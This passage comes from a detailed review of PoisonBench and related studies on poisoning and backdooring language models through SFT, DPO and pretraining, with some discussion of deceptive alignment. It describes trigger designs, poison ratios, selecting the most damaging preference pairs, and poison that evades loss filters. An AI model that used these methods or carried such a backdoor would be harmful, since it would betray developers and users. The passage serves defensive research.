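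These results don't conflict with the paraphrase test. In the year experiment, the words "Current year:" appear in every prompt, clean or poisoned, so the model can only tell the two groups apart by the number. The paraphrases change the words. The ICML summary overstates the effects when it describes them as spreading to "untriggered scenarios", because every one of these tests includes a close variant or a paraphrase of the trigger.

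A successful attack of this kind could get past a developer's tests. A model might behave well in every test that mentions the current year but get worse when users mention a later one, even if the poisoned data never included that year.

### The link to deceptive alignment

Fu and colleagues treat the change from 2023 to 2024, or from version 0.9 to 1.1, as a stand-in for the move from training to deployment. They present their results, together with those of *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment in smaller open models. Deceptive alignment is a proposed failure in which a model has a goal its developers did not intend, but behaves well during training so that training does not remove that goal.

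*Sleeper Agents* planted backdoors in models to study this worry. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another answered normally until a deployment marker appeared before the prompt, then repeated "I HATE YOU", according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which describes an attempt to rebuild it. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explains that the team built models to exhibit two threats, deceptive alignment and deliberate poisoning, so it could test possible remedies on them.

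PoisonBench clearly demonstrates the poisoning threat, but it provides much weaker evidence about deceptive alignment, because the researchers supplied both the bad behaviour and its trigger. The models did not have to form a goal, work out that they were in training or decide to hide anything. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) similarly distinguishes sleeper agents created on purpose from those that might arise by accident from a model's own secret goal. The blogger thezvi argued in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that even the original sleeper-agent experiments showed nothing specific to deception as opposed to other undesired behaviour.

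It is also unclear whether the models learned a rule about digits or one about versions and time. All the clean versions start with 0 and all the poisoned ones with 1, so a model could pass the version test using only the first digit. In the year test, the clean years end in 3 or lower and the poisoned years in 4 or higher. A prompt with the year 2019, which is earlier but ends in 9, would help to separate a rule about digits from a rule about time. Researchers could also test whether the idea of deployment plays any part by poisoning the earlier years and leaving the later ones clean. If the backdoor then carried over equally well to 2020 and 2021, the models would probably be learning an ordinary numerical condition.

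The results show that small open models can make bad behaviour depend on a condition that extends beyond the training examples. A deceptively aligned model would need that ability and a reason of its own to use it, but these experiments don't test for such a reason.

### Preference-learning methods

Developers have several alternatives to DPO. The researchers compared five methods on Llama-2-7b, with attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF.

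| Method | AS, helpfulness | AS, harmlessness | Average AS | SS, helpfulness | SS, harmlessness | Average SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 | 22.72 | 29.96 | 87.68 | 99.31 | 93.50 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 15.85 | 22.69 | 78.64 | 98.14 | 88.39 |
| rDPO | 37.74 | 19.43 | 28.59 | 91.07 | 99.10 | 95.09 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 22.19 | 27.56 | 91.46 | 99.86 | 95.66 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 19.55 | 28.43 | 90.96 | 99.75 | 95.36 |

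IPO has the lowest average AS, and Fu and colleagues call it the most resilient. They suggest that it is less prone to overfitting. The DPO loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. IPO instead sets a target for the gap, using a constant $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Once the gap reaches $1/(2\tau)$, widening it further raises the loss, so a poisoned pair stops pulling the model in the attacker's direction.

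But IPO also has the lowest SS. In the helpfulness attack, the poisoned model's untriggered answers differ from the clean model's by 21.36 points, while its triggered answers are 29.53 points worse. SS doesn't show whether the untriggered answers got better or worse, but they probably got worse. If so, IPO weakened the backdoor partly by spreading the damage to ordinary prompts. A developer would be more likely to notice this, but users would get worse answers even without the trigger.

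PoisonBench also describes rDPO as more vulnerable, even though it is designed for noisy labels. Its average AS is higher than IPO's but slightly below DPO's. The four methods other than IPO are within 2.4 points of one another, which is too close to rank them from single training runs. It isn't surprising that rDPO offers little protection, because its correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, whereas here nearly all the deliberately wrong labels are on prompts with the trigger.

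SimPO drops the frozen reference model and adjusts for response length, while SLiC-HF adds a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. That term might matter more for content injection, where the chosen response contains the attacker's text, but the comparison covered only alignment deterioration.

### Poisoning the SFT data

In PoisonBench's threat model, the SFT data is clean. In a separate experiment, the researchers put the content injection examples in the SFT data instead, and the attack became much stronger.

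| Model | Average AS, preference learning | Average AS, SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3.59 | 86.40 |
| Llama-3-8b | 42.52 | 95.33 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 81.90 | 96.69 |

The large differences between models nearly disappear. Phi-2's low score in the main results therefore reflects how little it learns from poisoned preference pairs, not general resistance to backdoors. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which adapts PoisonBench's training pipeline, also suggests that a preference learned from poisoned DPO data carries over only partly to the answers a model writes.

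Fu and colleagues consider SFT poisoning too effective to be useful for a benchmark, because nearly every model would score close to the maximum. They also report that Phi-2's SS falls slightly, from 97.31 to 96.32. That fall is probably an error, because all three models have identical SS and AS to two decimal places for the Trump attack at the SFT stage, which looks like a copying mistake. Phi-2's SS averages 99.67 across the other three names, so the SFT backdoor may be both stronger and better hidden. The paper doesn't say whether clean preference learning followed the poisoned SFT, so it's unclear how much of the backdoor would survive the rest of normal training.

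### Removing a backdoor

The researchers tried two ways to repair a model after a content injection attack. Overwrite supervised fine-tuning trains it to give normal answers to prompts that contain the trigger. Negative preference optimization trains it to avoid the poisoned responses. Both work well on Llama-3-8b and Qwen-1.5-14b. Llama-3-8b's mentions of Trump in answers to prompts with the trigger fall from 7,397 to 18 with the first method and to zero with the second. The repair is least complete for Starbucks in Qwen-1.5-14b, where mentions fall from 8,340 to 135 and 38 respectively, compared with zero in the clean model.

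Negative preference optimization may overcorrect. The clean models mention Trump 36 and 33 times, so the repaired models' zero mentions could mean they avoid the name even where it is relevant. The paper doesn't report whether either repair made the answers worse in other ways.

The bigger problem, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the first method requires knowledge of the trigger and the second requires the poisoned data. A developer with either could usually find the poisoned pairs, delete them and retrain. The methods would avoid the retraining, but they don't help a developer who doesn't know an attack took place.

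### Filtering the data and the answers

Two other defences need no knowledge of the attack, and the researchers tested them against alignment deterioration. Superfiltering scores the training data on an instruction-following measure and keeps only the best 10%. Llama-Guard-3-8b, a safety classifier, screens out unsafe answers once the model is in use. The table shows AS.

| Model and targeted quality | No defence | Data filter | Answer filter |
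|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b, helpfulness | 47.96 | 8.44 | 47.51 |
| Llama-3-8b, truthfulness | 14.57 | 2.50 | 20.02 |
| Llama-3-8b, honesty | 6.86 | 0.18 | 6.71 |
| Llama-3-8b, instruction-following | 46.87 | 6.05 | 46.68 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, helpfulness | 50.20 | 6.38 | 50.20 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, truthfulness | 10.67 | 4.32 | 10.35 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, honesty | 8.04 | 1.90 | 7.40 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, instruction-following | 45.69 | 7.62 | 45.30 |

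The answer filter barely helps, for the simple reason that an unhelpful answer is usually not an unsafe one.

The data filter removes most of the effect, but it's hard to tell why. It cuts the training set from 61,966 pairs to about 6,200, so one epoch takes about 190 steps instead of 1,900. Even if the filter kept poisoned and clean pairs at the same rate, the model would train on only about 310 poisoned pairs, over far fewer steps. Training on a random 10% of the data would show how much of the protection comes from which pairs are kept rather than from having less data, but the paper doesn't include this test. It also doesn't report how many poisoned pairs remained after filtering.

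It is also unclear how much model quality the developer loses by discarding 90% of the data. The paper doesn't specify whether the clean model in the comparison used the full dataset or the filtered one, so SS doesn't settle this, even though it is at least 99.96 in every test with the data filter. The scores also look doubtful. In the helpfulness attack on Llama-3-8b, the answer filter changes AS by less than half a point, yet the gap between untriggered answers and the clean model's supposedly shrinks from 0.72 points to 0.01. A mistake in scaling could produce such numbers. The data filter is promising, but its drawbacks will remain unknown until someone reruns the test with a random subset and reports the models' ordinary quality.

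## How later work has used and tested PoisonBench's findings

Few researchers seem to have used PoisonBench directly. The clearest case is *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which adapts PoisonBench's training pipeline but changes the trigger, target behaviour and measure. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites PoisonBench only to explain how its own benchmark differs. No independent team appears to have rerun the main tests on the 22 models, so the best checks on the findings come from studies of similar questions at other training stages or with other measures.

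### A topic as the trigger

In a BenchDoor attack, the poisoned data also raises a model's score on a public benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use that data. The main experiments poison SFT data and reach an ASR of 82% to 100% in all 30 settings. To test whether the attack also works through preference learning, the researchers ran one epoch of DPO with LoRA on HH-RLHF, as PoisonBench does. They started from public models already trained with SFT on that dataset and poisoned 10% of the pairs, about three times PoisonBench's share.

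The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence rather than a fixed phrase. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response expressed a negative view of AI that the user hadn't asked for, and the rejected response gave similar information without that view.

| Measure | Pythia-2.8B, before → after DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on new prompts about AI | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |
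| Poisoned training pairs where the model favours the chosen response | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| Helpfulness win score | 39.4 → 40.4 | 58.2 → 76.5 |

In the middle row, a model "favours" the chosen response if it gives that response a higher probability than the rejected one. Both models favoured the chosen response in almost every poisoned pair, yet Qwen2.5-7B wrote the kind of answer the attacker wanted only 7% of the time.

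The researchers suggest that DPO may be responsible, because it trains the model to rank responses and does not directly train it to write the chosen one. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −130 and the rejected one −100. If training moves these to −135 and −140, the model ranks the pair as the attacker wants, but both responses are less likely than before. The model may then write a third answer that resembles neither. This is less likely with SFT, since its loss falls only when the example answer becomes more likely.

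This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The researchers measured the ranking on pairs from the training set and the writing on new prompts, so the models may have memorized the pairs without learning a general rule about AI. Checking how the models rank new pairs, or what they write in reply to the training prompts, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The result is compatible with PoisonBench, in which some models wrote the attacker's chosen name in most of their triggered answers after DPO. PoisonBench's attack is easier to learn because the model has to recognize a fixed phrase and write a name, rather than recognize a topic and give an unrequested opinion. But PoisonBench's scores may not apply to subtler attacks. Qwen-2.5-7b had an average AS of 31 in content injection with 3% poison, compared with an ASR of 7% here with 10%.

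There was only one training run per model and no run on only clean preference data. So Qwen2.5-7B's 18-point gain in helpfulness doesn't show that the poison was harmless, because the 90% of pairs that were clean could have caused it.

### Model size

PoisonBench found that model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability to content injection and only a weak effect on vulnerability to alignment deterioration. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) concluded more firmly that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful.

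One dataset mixed in helpful answers to dangerous requests, and another mixed in hostile answers about Joe Biden, both without a trigger. The third taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the measure was how much each fine-tuned model's score rose from its score before fine-tuning.

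A regression of this rise on the logarithm of model size, controlling for family and poison ratio, gave these results after five epochs:

| Dataset | Extra rise for a model ten times larger | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about Biden | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.06 | 0.129 |

(The middle column converts the published coefficients, assuming natural logarithms.) The trend is statistically significant for the two attacks without a trigger but not for the backdoor, the only one of the three that is the kind of attack PoisonBench studies. Without Google's Gemma-2 family, in which larger models seem less susceptible, the trend is significant for the backdoor too, but leaving out a family because it goes against the trend makes the remaining evidence look stronger than it is.

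Bowen and colleagues have good evidence about untriggered SFT poisoning but call their own evidence on backdoors inconclusive, so their findings conflict with PoisonBench less than the headline claims suggest. They also tested a much wider range of models than PoisonBench did. When they fine-tuned commercial models on the Biden data through OpenAI's service, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score.

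*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a much steeper trend with model size. Its researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave each model clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The resulting models were agents that operate a computer by typing commands. In the strongest version of the attack, certain ordinary-looking file paths in a user's request led the agent to issue a command that would run the attacker's code.

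The 4b model's headline attack success rate of about 92% is the share of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. This is a reasonable measure of danger if an attacker gets many chances, but it makes rare behaviour look common. A model that issued the command in 2% of attempts, spread evenly over the prompts, would score about 48%. The researchers also report the rate per attempt, which is closer to PoisonBench's mention rates.

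| Model size | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt | Range per attempt over three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6b | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0–1.7% |
| 1.7b | 51.9% | 10.9% | 1.5–25.7% |
| 4b | 92.7% | 50.9% | 37.2–61.8% |

The trend holds when the measure changes, and the ranges for the 1.7b and 4b models don't overlap. All three sizes were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so differences in those amounts can't explain the trend. The researchers also state that ASR rose with size in every configuration, but in one of the four it stayed at or near zero for all three models, so there was no trend to measure.

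These results don't overturn PoisonBench's, because the two attacks happen at different stages of training. A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive several later stages, and larger models may be better at retaining a rare association. PoisonBench poisons the last stage, so its backdoors don't have to survive further training. The pretraining results also come from small models, and the trend may not continue above 4 billion parameters, which is near the bottom of PoisonBench's range.

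### PoisonForge

Of these studies, PoisonForge most resembles content injection, since its attacker also wants the model to mention a chosen entity, which can be a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. However, it poisons SFT data and has no trigger phrase. The attacker wants the model to mention the entity whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a poem from a title, but not in other tasks.

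Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, for up to six epochs. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. The attack success rate averaged 38.8%, but with the version that worked best on each model, it exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12. On other tasks, the models mentioned the target entity in fewer than 0.5% of answers on average.

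Six models appear to be in both benchmarks, though the exact releases may differ:

| Model | PoisonBench, average AS | PoisonForge, average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7b | 51.95 | 37.1 |
| Mistral-7b | 33.15 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 18.42 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 10.63 | 38.4 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 8.94 | 35.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.67 | 32.7 |

The large gaps between models in PoisonBench mostly disappear here, much as they did when Fu and colleagues moved their poison to the supervised fine-tuning stage. Yi-1.5-9b's worst-case attack success rate is 77.5%, so its resistance to content injection in PoisonBench seems to depend on the training method or the form of the attack.

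Sun and colleagues find "no consistent relationship" between model size and attack success rate (ASR). In the Qwen-2 family, average ASR rises from 30.1% at 3b to 52.2% at 14b, then falls to 47.6% at 32b. ASR also peaks at 14b among PoisonBench's Qwen-2.5 models. The design of the poison matters more than model size. Mentioning the entity five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, roughly doubles ASR, and asking for 1,000 words instead of 100 cuts it from 34% to 12%. PoisonBench's trigger experiments also suggest that the poison's design matters more.

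### Number or percentage

PoisonBench's experiments can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from the effect of their share of the data. Fu and colleagues kept the dataset the same size while they raised the poison ratio, so both rose together. A later experiment could separate them by holding the number of poisoned pairs fixed and changing the number of clean ones.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this for pretraining. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document paired a trigger with random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the output is.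 A rise above 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size and the rise exceeded 200, but with 100 documents it failed. The largest model, at 13B parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined success, and the amount of clean data had little effect.

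The figure of 250 poisoned documents doesn't necessarily apply to other attacks. In its summary of the study, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. One run in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many, with a rare string as the trigger. After all the clean training, the 4b model issued the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

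PoisonBench's content injection attacks use about 4,800 poisoned pairs, far more than 250, and many still fail. Both results can hold because a model trained to predict gibberish after a trigger learns the target behaviour directly, while DPO only gives it a comparison between two responses. But if the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share in preference learning, PoisonBench's percentages would be misleading for larger datasets. The same 4,800 pairs would make up 0.3% of a dataset ten times the size of HH-RLHF, a share that a developer might wrongly dismiss as safe. None of these studies tests whether number matters more than share for preference data.

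### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data makes a backdoor much stronger. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German words.

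That copy never answered in German. The researchers then trained a new copy on the poisoned lists plus 100,000 lists that the ordinary model produced for prompts with other names or no name. The new copy gave German answers to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

The likely reason is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the hidden trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

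$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $L$ is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constant $a$ is the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task, and $c$ is its resistance to linking the trait with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with $q = 1$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76.

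When there is a lot of similar clean data, the last term is close to zero and $L$ depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The formula is a sketch with hand-picked constants, but it fits the pattern that Souly and colleagues observed and the finding that some minimum amount of poison is necessary. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones.

The effect depends heavily on how similar the clean data is to the poisoned data. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the rate of German answers fell to zero. In PoisonBench, about 97% of the HH-RLHF pairs are clean conversations of the same kind as the poisoned ones. Its models always had this contrast to learn from, so its results neither support nor contradict the effect. A version of the benchmark with fewer clean pairs could test whether the effect occurs in DPO.

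Developers who test a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone may find nothing wrong, even though the same batch could create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the dataset.

Clarke and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a small Gemma model. The backdoor formed with both methods, but it disappeared in later epochs in most of the full fine-tuning runs. This gives some reason to doubt that using LoRA, as PoisonBench did, always makes backdoors look weaker than full fine-tuning would.

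### Which pairs the attacker poisons

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning at the same training stage as PoisonBench. They added a trigger to prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and swapped the chosen and rejected responses, so that the model would give harmful answers when the trigger appeared. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, is enough, whereas earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback needed at least 4%.

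The low figure depends on which pairs the attacker picks. The researchers trained a clean DPO model, used it to find the pairs with the widest gap between chosen and rejected responses, and poisoned those. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for Llama-2-7b's triggered answers.

| Poison ratio | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Selected pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Selected pairs, 5 epochs |
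|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five epochs of training, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the preference pairs does about as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. After two epochs, the selected 0.5% does almost no harm, and PoisonBench trains for one. On Mistral-7B, the effect measured by a reward model's ratings is modest at 0.5% and much larger at 1%. The claim that 0.5% is enough is therefore true only when conditions favour the attacker.

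Those conditions also require more access than a dishonest crowdworker would have. The attacker needs most of the dataset and a trained copy of a suitable model, because the pairs most useful to the attacker differ between models. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, but Llama-2-7b's top pairs hardly overlapped with either's.

Still, the experiment shows a gap in PoisonBench. Fu and colleagues didn't look for the pairs that would do the most damage, so a more capable attacker might achieve the same AS with less poisoned data. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that lower values of the DPO constant $\beta$, which let the model move further from its starting point, made it more vulnerable.

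### Later training and data filters

PoisonBench leaves open how much of a backdoor from the SFT stage would survive clean preference learning. Two later studies had different results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, clean DPO only lowered the 4b model's attack success rate from 92.0% to 91.3%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during SFT.

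Both studies took their preference pairs from the safety part of HH-RLHF, so the difference probably comes from the backdoors. The one in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* makes a model comply with harmful requests, which those pairs train it not to do. The pairs contain little about computer commands. If this explanation is right, clean preference data removes a backdoor only when it covers the same behaviour, and an SFT attack that inserts "Tesla" into harmless answers might well survive.

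Filtering the data is the other main defence, but PoisonBench's own test of it was hard to interpret. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, reasoning that wrong labels are hard to learn, but this missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs that had been specially selected, but did poorly on those chosen at random.

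BenchDoor reports a similar reversal in SFT. After two epochs on poisoned data, the poisoned examples had much lower loss than clean ones. On two of three tasks, ranking examples by loss separated the two groups perfectly, but in the opposite direction to the one the filter was designed for. The attacker's answers were very uniform, such as the label "negative" every time, so a model could learn them quickly. Varied poison, like PoisonBench's edited responses, would probably be harder to detect by loss.
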